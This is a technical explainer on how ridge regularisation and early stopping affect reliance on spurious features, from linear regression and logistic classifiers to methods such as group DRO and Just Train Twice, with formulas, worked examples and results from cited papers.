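The data here vary along a single direction, so ridge and early stopping multiply the weights on z₁ and the spurious feature by the same fraction. The two weights therefore stay equal whatever the value of λ or t.

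For any number of core features z, let the spurious feature be γᵀz. Its minimum-norm weight is

w = β*ᵀΠγ/(1 + γᵀΠγ).

This is large when the label and the spurious feature depend on the core features in similar ways along the directions that the training data reveal. Using the spurious feature then adds weights of w(I − Π)γ along the unseen directions. With Σ as the covariance of the core features in the test data, define

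H = γᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β*

G = γᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)γ.

H is the covariance between the unseen part of the label and the unseen part of the spurious feature, and G is the variance of the latter. Using the spurious feature with weight w changes the expected squared error by w²G − 2wH, so removing it hurts exactly when w and H have the same sign and |w| is less than 2|H|/G. This means that removal hurts only if the relation between the spurious feature and the label in the training data roughly holds in the directions that the training data missed.

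Removing the spurious feature can affect groups of people differently. Suppose a third core feature z₃ also has a true weight of 2, and the spurious feature is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. After training on the same kind of example, a model that uses the spurious feature gives z₂ the correct weight of 2 but gives z₃ a weight of −2. Removing the feature makes predictions worse for a group that varies mainly in z₂ and better for one that varies mainly in z₃.

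Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can help or hurt even when the data is balanced so that the feature and the label are independent in both training and test sets, because the effect also depends on the core features. Removing one of several spurious features can also make the model rely more on the others. In an example with two spurious features, removing one raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

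Their experiments with small neural networks fit this account. They trained one network on 1,000 labelled pairs of handwritten digits to identify the left digit. The right digit matched the left one in 90% of pairs, and an extra input gave the right digit's value. Removing that input raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%, but lowered it from 96.6% to 94.8% on matched pairs and from 92.7% to 92.1% overall. The difference between the models with and without the input narrowed with more training data, as expected if unseen directions cause it.

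Khani and Liang also describe a way to drop the spurious feature without changing the predictions. They use the model trained with the feature to label a large set of unlabelled examples, then train a second model on those labels without the feature. In the linear setting, the second model reproduces the first model's predictions exactly, including any mistakes along the unseen directions.

### Hidden penalties

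In the risk formula of Wu and colleagues, many weak directions together act as an extra penalty. Inputs unrelated to the label can have the same effect. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) prove this in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data* by adding random inputs to a dataset and taking the minimum-norm solution. If the variances of the random inputs sum to nλ, the weights on the original inputs approach those of ridge regression with penalty λ as the number of random inputs grows.

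The proof takes only a few steps. If X_all contains both the original and the random inputs, the minimum-norm weights are X_allᵀ(X_all X_allᵀ)⁻¹y. The matrix X_all X_allᵀ holds the inner products between examples. The random inputs add about nλ to each example's product with itself and almost nothing to the products between different examples, so the matrix approaches XXᵀ + nλI. The weights on the original inputs are then

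Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y,

which is another way to write the ridge solution. The random inputs fit whatever ridge would leave unfitted. The model therefore matches every training label exactly, yet its weights on object and background are those of a penalised model.

Longer training cannot remove this penalty, because gradient flow fits the original inputs as it would if the analyst had added the penalty explicitly.

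Bombari and Mondelli prove a related result for a nonlinear model called a random features model. It computes p random weighted sums of the 2d inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation) to each, and trains only the weights on the results. Their theorem requires n and d to be in proportion, p to be much larger than n, and the activation to be an odd function. The model's output on a new input then approaches that of linear ridge regression with penalty

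λ̃ = (2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p)(λ/μ₁²).

Here, in the activation's expansion in Hermite polynomials, μ₁ measures the linear part and μ̃² is the squared size of the nonlinear part. The nonlinear part acts like the random inputs in Kobak and colleagues' theorem because its values on different examples are almost unrelated. Even with λ = 0, the first term of the formula remains.

The choice of activation therefore affects reliance on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli compare tanh, for which μ̃²/μ₁² is about 0.1, with a nearly linear activation, h₁ + 0.1h₃, for which it is about 0.01 (h₁ and h₃ are the first and third Hermite polynomials). With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the effective penalties at λ = 0 are about 0.04 and 0.004. On data like their earlier simulation, the linear formula gives C ≈ 0.13 for tanh and 0.02 for the nearly linear activation. Their simulations also show clear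 reliance at zero penalty for tanh and almost none for the nearly linear activation.

Earlier theorems of this kind showed only that the two models have matching training and test errors. This one shows that their individual outputs also match, even for inputs from a different distribution, such as photographs in which another object has replaced the original. Bombari and Mondelli also trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on boats and trucks, and found substantial reliance when the penalty was almost zero. The theorem does not cover those networks, because their first layer was trained too, but it offers a plausible explanation for the result.

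### When the best penalty is negative

If the hidden penalty is already too strong, adding more penalty makes predictions worse. Kobak and colleagues found signs of this when they used gene activity to predict ten clinical measurements in 64 rats. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty was clearly best. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements and almost as good as the best for four others.

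They reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 64 examples. All the inputs were positively correlated and had the same true weight, so the signal lay along the direction of highest variance, while the many weak directions acted as a hidden penalty. Above about 600 inputs, the best penalty was negative. With 1,000 inputs it was −150 in their units, or about −2.3 in the notation used here. By the effective-penalty formula, this correction is small, raising the share of the leading coordinate that the model keeps from about 87% at λ = 0 to about 89%.

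Negative penalties are also risky, because the share of the fit kept along a direction, s/(s + λ), grows without limit as λ approaches −s. Kobak and colleagues tested them with 64 handwritten digits and 2,000 random features, and a penalty of about −1.25 did best on average. That average excluded 20 of the 100 training sets, which had small eigenvalues and very large errors at some negative penalties. Gradient flow from a zero start cannot act as a negative penalty, because the share it keeps never exceeds 1. Gradient descent can if its steps overshoot.

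Patil and colleagues work out more generally when the best penalty is negative. If the true weights favour no direction on average, the best penalty is always positive. In an overparameterised model whose signal lies mainly along high-variance directions, it can be negative. A shift between the training and test data can also make it negative. For example, when the training inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the best penalty is always positive if the test data follow the same distribution, but it can be negative if the test inputs vary more along the signal.

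However, a negative penalty does little about spurious features. In the simulation with 400 examples and 800 inputs, the lowest penalty for which the effective-penalty formula has a valid solution is about −0.10. That penalty would reduce C only from 0.34 to 0.30, and it would greatly increase the effect of label noise.

### Memorising the exceptions

A model with enough weights can also use a spurious feature for most examples and memorise the ones where that feature predicts the wrong label. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyses this in a linear model. The label and a spurious attribute are each +1 or −1, and they agree in most examples. One core input equals the label plus noise, and one spurious input equals the attribute plus a smaller amount of noise.

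The remaining N inputs contain only noise, with a fixed total variance. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The model can then use the noise inputs to correct its output on one training example without affecting its output on the others, which is what Sagawa and colleagues mean by memorising.

Memorising an example adds to the squared length of the weights. A model that uses only the core feature has to memorise every example whose core input is misleading, which is a constant share of the n examples, while a model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise just the minority. If the minority is small enough, using the spurious feature gives the shorter weight vector, so the minimum-norm solution uses it.

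Sagawa and colleagues prove that a model with more parameters than training examples can misclassify at least two thirds of the group it does worst on. Their proof assumes an extreme imbalance, in which the majority makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. With the same imbalance and unlimited data, a model without noise inputs has an error below one quarter in every group if training reweights the examples so that each group counts equally.

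Their model is a classifier with a logistic loss, but a squared-loss version shows how a penalty changes the outcome. Let example i have weight ωᵢ in the loss, and let v be the total variance of the noise inputs. Once the model has chosen the best amount of memorisation for each example, the squared error that its core and spurious inputs leave on example i counts with weight

1/(n/ωᵢ + v/λ).

As λ approaches zero, the v/λ term dominates and every example counts equally, so the reweighting has no effect. A larger λ penalises memorising more heavily, so the intended weights take effect again.

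The next table is for 3,000 examples, 5% of them in the minority, with v = 1, core noise of variance 1 and no spurious noise. Reweighting is meant to make each minority example count 19 times as much as a majority example.

| Penalty λ | Actual ratio of example weights | Core weight | Spurious weight | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.76 | over 99% |
| 0.0001 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 98% |
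| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 16% |

The average error meanwhile rises from about 5% to 16%, because the spurious feature predicts the correct label for 95% of examples. A penalty helps here only when combined with reweighting. If all examples start with equal weights, the ratio is 1 at every λ.

Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues follow this pattern. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they trained networks to predict hair colour, which correlates with gender. Among reweighted networks with a weak penalty, the worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for large ones. A strong penalty reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models on all three of their datasets but increased the average error. Without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every penalty.

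Discarding majority examples until all groups were the same size worked better still. On CelebA, this left only 3.4% of the data for training, and a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The network had far fewer misleading core inputs to memorise, so relying on the core feature no longer required a longer weight vector.

Early stopping can keep the model relying mainly on the core feature in the squared-loss version too. Gradient flow fits the core and spurious inputs by about t = 5, but memorising an example takes until about t = n/(ωᵢv), which is 300 for a minority example and 5,700 for a majority one. Between fitting those inputs and memorising the examples, the model relies mainly on the core feature, and further training moves weight to the spurious feature. In the noise-free example with two features, by contrast, longer training eventually removed the spurious weight.

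### Model size and differences between groups

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) studies whether larger models widen differences in error between two groups. It compares the gap in test error between the groups when one model is trained on both with the gap when a separate model is trained on each. The joint model amplifies the difference if its gap is larger.

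Subramonian and colleagues used ridge regression on m random projections of d inputs, so m sets the number of trained weights. In their experiment on regularisation, the groups were the same size and had the same label noise. Within each group, the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variances. That variance could differ between groups, and the groups had different true weights. The number of inputs was 0.75 times the number of training examples. They varied m and λ, and used λ = 1/t to represent training time.

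With a strong penalty or little training, the two gaps were about equal at every model size. As the penalty fell, models with more weights than examples generally amplified the difference, while smaller models reduced it. Both effects then levelled off. Models with about as many weights as examples first reduced the difference and later amplified it, so an intermediate penalty or stopping time could make the difference smallest.

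This is only indirect evidence about spurious features, because the data contained none. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that large models may discover "shortcut" associations as training progresses, but this experiment could not show that. The larger joint models had more weights than training examples, but their predictions were still linear in the original inputs. With 0.75 inputs per example, they could not fit arbitrary labels exactly. The separate models could, because each had half as many examples.

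The theory also predicts that a joint model will have similar errors on two groups that differ only in label noise, while separate models will not. An experiment tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in random colours. Colour defined the groups, and the labels were wrong for 5% of red digits and 25% of green ones. As training continued, a convolutional network had a small gap in error between the groups when trained on both together, and a much larger gap when trained on each separately. This supports the account of label noise, but not the claim that larger models amplify differences.

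Subramonian and colleagues caution that λ = 1/t may not track the effect of training time closely, and that ordinary gradient descent may add discrepancies. They take some reassurance from the 1.69 bound, but a bound on each group's error does not bound the gap between the groups. If the ridge errors are 1.0 and 0.9, the bound allows early-stopping errors of 1.0 and 1.5, which would make the gap five times as large and reverse its direction. Their results for the penalty are therefore better supported than those for training time.

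### Weights left over from the start

The agreement between zero penalty and unlimited training depends on starting the weights at zero. Gradient flow never changes the coordinate along a direction with s = 0, so a nonzero starting value stays there. The ridge solution is zero along such a direction, regardless of where training starts.

For the single photograph with object and background inputs of 1 and a label of 1, gradient descent from zero leads to weights of ½ and ½. If it starts with an object weight of 0 and a background weight of 1, the model already fits the photograph, so the weights never change and the model relies entirely on the background. A penalty of λ = 0.01 brings the weights closer together, but their difference shrinks only as exp(−λt), so at t = 100 they are still about 0.31 and 0.68.

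This slow decay can produce grokking, where a model fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that this happens in ridge regression trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. Gradient descent on the training loss quickly corrects the weights along directions present in the training data. Along the other directions, each step only multiplies what remains of the starting weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. The time until the model predicts new data well is therefore proportional to 1/λ, so a smaller penalty makes it longer.

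For Xu and colleagues' standard experiment, with 100 examples, 1,000 inputs, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 until at least step 12,000. Someone who stopped training when the training error levelled off would keep most of the random starting weight. The delay grows only logarithmically with the size of the starting weights. The theorem assumes noiseless labels, and Xu and colleagues leave the noisy case open.

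*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) shows that the delay comes from leftover weights along directions that are constant in the training data but vary in new data. Background colour is an example if every training photograph shows a boat against blue. Without momentum, the leftover weight along these directions takes about (1/ηλ) × log(initial size/tolerance) steps to fall within a chosen tolerance. If neither the training data nor new data vary along a direction, its weight has no effect on predictions.

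Momentum of 0.9 makes the starting weights decay about ten times as fast if the penalty is part of the loss. Momentum gives no such speed-up if the program shrinks the weights in a separate step, as some optimisers do. The starting weights can therefore last much longer in one program than in another with the same nominal penalty.

A delay can occur without a penalty. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that irrelevant weights can decay slowly when the number of weights is just below the number needed to fit the training data exactly. The smallest eigenvalue is then close to zero, so gradient descent takes a long time to remove those weights. A penalty that is too strong can prevent the model from ever reaching the target accuracy.

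In neural networks, a delay that scales as 1/(ηλ) can also have another cause. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) reports this scaling in networks where the delay comes from features that continue to change after the training data are fitted. This scaling alone is therefore not enough to show that a network is slowly losing its starting weights.

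## Do the results hold for classifiers, and how are the two methods used in practice?

Ridge penalties and early stopping still behave alike when a linear model classifies with the logistic loss, the usual choice, but a spurious feature loses its influence far more slowly than under squared loss. Researchers have used both methods in image networks to protect the groups on which a model does worst. Both helped when the training objective also gave those groups extra weight, and made things worse when it did not.

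### What the logistic loss changes

Suppose the label y is +1 for a boat and −1 for anything else, and the model predicts a boat when its output xᵀβ is positive. The margin is y times the output, so it is positive whenever the prediction is right. The logistic loss is the average over the examples of

log(1 + exp(−margin)).

Squared loss is lowest when each output equals its label, and it penalises an output of 3 for a boat labelled 1 as heavily as an output of −1. Logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero.

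Early in training, logistic loss behaves much like squared loss. For small margins m, it is close to (m − 2)²/8 plus a constant, which is a squared loss with labels of ±2. Gradient flow therefore starts by fitting the directions in the same order as under the usual squared loss, but at a quarter of the speed.

The difference appears later if the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Overparameterised models usually make the data separable. Doubling such a weight vector doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. (The classifier that Jain and colleagues analysed used squared loss, which finite weights can minimise.) Under gradient descent the weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches the widest-margin separator, the weight vector of length one whose smallest margin is as large as possible.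 This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with its margin, so the examples with the smallest margins eventually dominate. A ridge penalty keeps the weights finite, and their direction approaches the same separator as λ shrinks to zero.

Growing weights also make a logistic model overconfident, because they push its predicted probabilities, 1/(1 + exp(−output)), towards 0 or 1. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study this effect with noisy labels in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Without stopping, the logistic loss on new data goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities stay wrong. With a well-chosen stopping time, the probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows.

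Early stopping can also reduce classification error. For one family of problems with few useful directions, Wu and colleagues prove that every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least a constant divided by √log n, where n is the number of training examples. Going from a thousand examples to a million lowers that bound by only 29%. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the required accuracy under early stopping, but exponentially for classifiers that fit every label.

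The proofs for early stopping extend easily to a ridge penalty, so the argument supports using either method over using neither. It assumes that the test data come from the training distribution and that the stopping time is chosen using the true weights.

### How far the two paths agree

The logistic loss has no formula for the shrinkage in each direction, as least squares does, because its curvature changes as the weights move. Comparisons of the two methods therefore rely on more general arguments. These compare the early-stopped weights at time t with the ridge weights, which minimise L(β) + (λ/2)‖β‖², where L is the training loss and λ = 1/t as before.

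*Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths* (2018), by Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar, gave the first general result. It shows that the paths of gradient flow and ridge regularisation stay close, with a suitable pairing of time and penalty, when the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Strong convexity means that the curvature stays above some positive number in every direction. The logistic loss is not strongly convex, because its curvature approaches zero as the margins grow.

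*An algorithmic view of ℓ₂ regularization and some path-following algorithms* (2021) helps to explain where the paths part. Write τ for 1/λ and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Differentiating the condition for the penalised minimum gives

dβ/dτ = −(I + τH)⁻¹∇L(β).

This is gradient flow when τ is small and close to Newton's method when τ is large. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it fits weak directions as readily as strong ones. The penalised path therefore becomes less selective as τ grows, which is one way to see why ridge separates strong from weak directions less sharply than early stopping does. The equation holds for any convex loss with continuous second derivatives.

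For losses that are convex but not strongly so, a short argument gives a bound that holds at every training time. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, build a general framework on it. Take any fixed weight vector z. Under gradient flow, half the squared distance to z changes at a rate of at most L(z) − L(β), by convexity. The training loss never rises, so adding up these changes from a zero start gives

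L(β_t) + ‖β_t − z‖²/(2t) ≤ L(z) + ‖z‖²/(2t).

The right-hand side is the ridge objective at λ = 1/t. Early-stopped weights therefore combine a low loss with a small norm, even though training does not penalise the norm. Paik and colleagues use this to show that the loss at time t plus ‖β_t‖²/(4t) lies between the minimum values of the ridge objective at λ = 1/(2t) and λ = 2/t. They also bound the error on new data for logistic and similar models, at the same rate as for ridge, and report that the two methods' paths agree closely in experiments with linear, logistic and Poisson regression.

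Wu and colleagues use the same inequality to compare the weights themselves. Let z be the ridge solution β_λ. Because of the penalty, the ridge objective at β_t exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖β_t − β_λ‖². Adding this to the inequality above leaves

‖β_t − β_λ‖² ≤ ½‖β_t‖².

The two weight vectors are therefore never more than 45 degrees apart, and the early-stopped one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge one. This holds for any smooth convex loss and any dataset, provided the steps are small enough.

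For spurious features, though, 45 degrees is a large difference. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the first ignores the background while the second relies on it as much as on the object. The theorem alone therefore cannot show that the two methods rely on a spurious feature to a similar degree.

On separable data, the angle between the two methods' weight vectors eventually shrinks to zero, because both methods approach the widest-margin separator. The distance between the vectors also shrinks to zero for some choice of λ at each t, even as both grow without limit, if the examples that determine the separator span every direction in which the training data vary. Wu and colleagues give a two-example dataset that breaks this condition, where the distance grows forever whatever the choice of λ. The guaranteed growth is only like the logarithm of the logarithm of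 the weights' length, so this matters more in theory than in practice.

### A spurious share that barely fades

Under squared loss and without noise, longer training removed the spurious weight quickly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that longer training does not remove it quickly in classifiers.

Their simplest example has an object input equal to the label, +1 or −1, and a background input that matches the label in a proportion p of the photographs. With p = 0.9, the background's correlation with the label is 0.8, as in the earlier noise-free example. The widest-margin separator gives the background no weight, because the object alone separates the classes and weight on the background would narrow the margin on the photographs where it disagrees with the label.

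The exponential loss, exp(−margin), behaves like the logistic loss once margins are large, and gradient flow on it has an exact solution here:

core weight + spurious weight = log(1 + 2pt)

core weight − spurious weight = log(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The next table gives the spurious weight divided by the core weight.

| Training time t | Squared loss, stopped | Exponential loss, stopped | Exponential loss, ridge with λ = 1/t |
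|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | below 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Under exponential loss, the spurious weight keeps rising towards ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 here. At that value, the majority and minority photographs push it equally hard in opposite directions. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing, as log t. The ratio falls below 0.05 at about t = 12 under squared loss and at about t = 6 billion under exponential loss. The last column shows that ridge does no better.

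Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same rate, a constant divided by log t, for a wider class of linear problems. Their proof requires that the core features determine the label, that the spurious feature take two values and be independent of the core features within each class, and that the widest-margin separator give the spurious feature no weight. The constant is zero when p is ½ and grows with p. They argue that the model learns the correlation in the first few steps, and that the gradients that would undo it shrink as the loss falls.

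How much harm this does depends on the shift. In the example, the core weight is always larger than the background weight, so the model classifies even a boat in dry dock correctly. But at t = 100 the core weight is about 4.1 and the background weight about 1.1, so a background input below −3.8 would make the model misclassify a boat.

The effect also appears in neural networks. To isolate it, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that did not, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating images does not change the widest-margin separator, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

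In other datasets the widest-margin separator uses the spurious feature, so no amount of training helps. Let r be the length of the shortest core-only weight vector that gives the minority examples a margin of 1, divided by the length of the shortest one that does so for all the examples. If the spurious feature is ±1, its weight in the separator is at least 1 − 2√r. With r = 0.04 the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the feature subtracts at least 1.2 from the margin, which can misclassify an example whose margin was 1. The separator uses the spurious feature for the same reason as in Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 linear model, where fitting a few exceptions takes less weight than fitting everything through the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues found that, in random features of handwritten digits, the required length grew with the number of examples, so r was small when the minority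 was small.

Step size can also matter. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) studies steps so large that some weights overshoot and swing back and forth with growing size. Such training would diverge under squared loss, but under logistic loss the swings die down because the curvature drops as the margins grow. However, a weight that matters only to examples with large margins can get stuck, because by the time the swings stop, those examples have almost no gradient left to correct it.

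In a small test with three inputs, Tarmoun and colleagues trained a model for 20,000 steps and then reversed the sign of one input in the test data. They describe this input as a spurious cue, like the background in a picture of a cat or dog. The weight remaining on it after training lowered the margins on the shifted data, and larger steps left more weight on it.

The comparison with a spurious correlation is loose, though. The training data are symmetric, so this input has no correlation with the label, and its weight comes entirely from its starting value of 0.15. If the weight had started at zero, it would have stayed there. On other datasets in the same paper, larger steps shrank the leftover weight, or shrank it and then enlarged it. The experiment shows that a short run with large steps can preserve the effect of an arbitrary starting value, but it gives no general reason to prefer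 small steps.

### Strong penalties and early stopping for the worst group

The best-known practical test of the two methods against spurious features is old, but it still explains how people use them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained image networks to minimise either the average loss, as usual, or the loss of whichever group was doing worst, which is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). A group is a combination of label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land.

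They tried each objective with a weak penalty and long training, with a much stronger penalty, and with early stopping. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Dataset and objective | Weak penalty, long training | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average loss | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, average loss | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
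| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |

With the ordinary training objective, ridge regularisation and early stopping both lowered accuracy on the worst group, and early stopping lowered it more. The linear theory predicts this when a model learns a spurious feature quickly, because either method leaves a model that has fitted the background but not yet the examples where the background is misleading.

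Group DRO worked when a strong penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting every training example. A large network trained for long enough fits them all, so every group's training loss is close to zero and the objective has no worst group left to improve. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the network can't fit every example, so fitting some means getting others wrong. Average accuracy fell by about 1 to 4 points. The two methods did about equally well here, though early stopping was slightly better on the worst group and the strong penalty was slightly better on average.

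The same reasoning applies to reweighting, which multiplies the loss on examples from rare classes by a larger number. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, work out its effect over time. They trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40 and common classes from rare ones by step 150, but it could not tell the two rare classes apart until step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all of them by step 70.

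Their theory replaces the network with a two-layer linear one in which every example has its own trainable features. As in the two-layer networks of Saxe and colleagues, the time needed to learn each distinction is inversely proportional to its strength, measured here in the table of labels. For a ten-to-one imbalance, the strengths are 3.16 between two common classes, 2.35 between a common and a rare class, and 1 between two rare classes. Weighting each example by one over the square root of its class's frequency changes the effective strengths to 3.32, 2.94 and 3.32, respectively. The slowest distinction then takes 1.13 times as long to learn as the fastest, down from 3.2 times.

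Both versions end at the same exact fit, so reweighting helps only if training stops before then. Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied rare classes, not spurious features, but the example with four types of photograph behaves similarly. If the analyst weights agreeing and disagreeing photographs so that they count equally, p becomes ½ in the formulas and the spurious weight stays at zero throughout training. The final separator is the same with or without reweighting, but an unweighted model takes billions of time units to get near it, so reweighting matters at any realistic stopping time.

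### Using a restrained model to find the exceptions

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which means knowing the spurious feature in advance and paying for the labels. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid this by first training a network with early stopping or a strong penalty, so that it relies on the spurious feature, and listing the training examples it gets wrong. Many of these are exceptions to the spurious pattern, such as boats in dry dock. The researchers then train a second network from scratch and give the listed examples much more weight.

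Over four image and text tasks, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, against 88.9% for group DRO. (The figure for ordinary training is higher than in the table above because the researchers tuned it for the worst group.)

In the linear photograph example with squared loss, the first stage fails if the object and background are on the same scale. The object then always has the larger weight, so the first model classifies even the exceptions correctly at every stopping time and every penalty, and the list is empty. If the background's scale is three times the object's, gradient flow misclassifies every exception until t = 1.6, and ridge does so for any λ above 0.52. Either method can produce the list, but only if the model learns the spurious feature first, and then only within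 a range of settings.

For years, researchers assumed that last condition held for networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves it for a two-layer network trained with logistic loss on fresh batches of d-dimensional data. The core feature is whether two inputs differ, which no linear function can compute, and the spurious feature is a single input.

Training has two main phases. The first takes a number of steps proportional to log log d divided by the step size. During this phase, the weights on the spurious input grow exponentially until the network's predictions depend on that input alone. In the second phase, the majority examples have large margins and contribute little gradient, so the network learns little of the core feature. If the share of exceptions shrinks fast enough as d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero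 on the exceptions, and stays there for as many steps as the network would have needed to learn the core feature without the spurious one.

In simulations with a fixed share of exceptions, the core feature catches up later, in separate neurons, while other neurons keep the spurious one. The paper analyses this stage only for a simplified single neuron, where the core feature grows at a rate of 2m(1 − m) log((1 − m)/m), with m the share of exceptions. The rate is 0.44 when exceptions make up 20% of the data and 0.09 when they make up 1%, so the core feature takes much longer to catch up when exceptions are rarer.

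*Just Train Twice* therefore needs its first stopping time to fall after the first phase ends and before the core feature catches up. Any earlier, the network's mistakes have little to do with the spurious feature, and the list would be close to random. Any later, the exceptions drop off the list. The proof supports the early limit, while the late one rests on the simulations and the simplified model. For someone who stops training once and uses the result, this same period is the worst time to stop, which fits the 6.7% on Waterbirds.

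The separate neurons also matter for Deep Feature Reweighting, a simpler remedy that keeps a trained network's features and refits only its last layer on data with balanced groups. It can work only if the network has already learned the core feature. Refitting the last layer is a linear classification problem, so results for linear classifiers apply to networks most directly here.

### What each method needs for tuning

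None of these methods removes the need for information about the spurious feature. They differ in how much they need and when.

| Method | Group labels in training | Data for choosing the penalty or stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | Held-out examples, with group labels if the aim is worst-group accuracy |
| Group DRO, or reweighting by group | Every example | Held-out examples with group labels |
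| *Just Train Twice* | None | A small held-out set with group labels |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Only for the examples used to refit the last layer | Held-out examples with group labels |

The last column matters because relying on the spurious feature raises average accuracy on ordinary held-out data, for classifiers as for regression. When Liu and colleagues tuned *Just Train Twice* by average accuracy, most of its advantage disappeared. A few hundred held-out photographs sorted by background can therefore help more than a better choice between a penalty and a stopping time.
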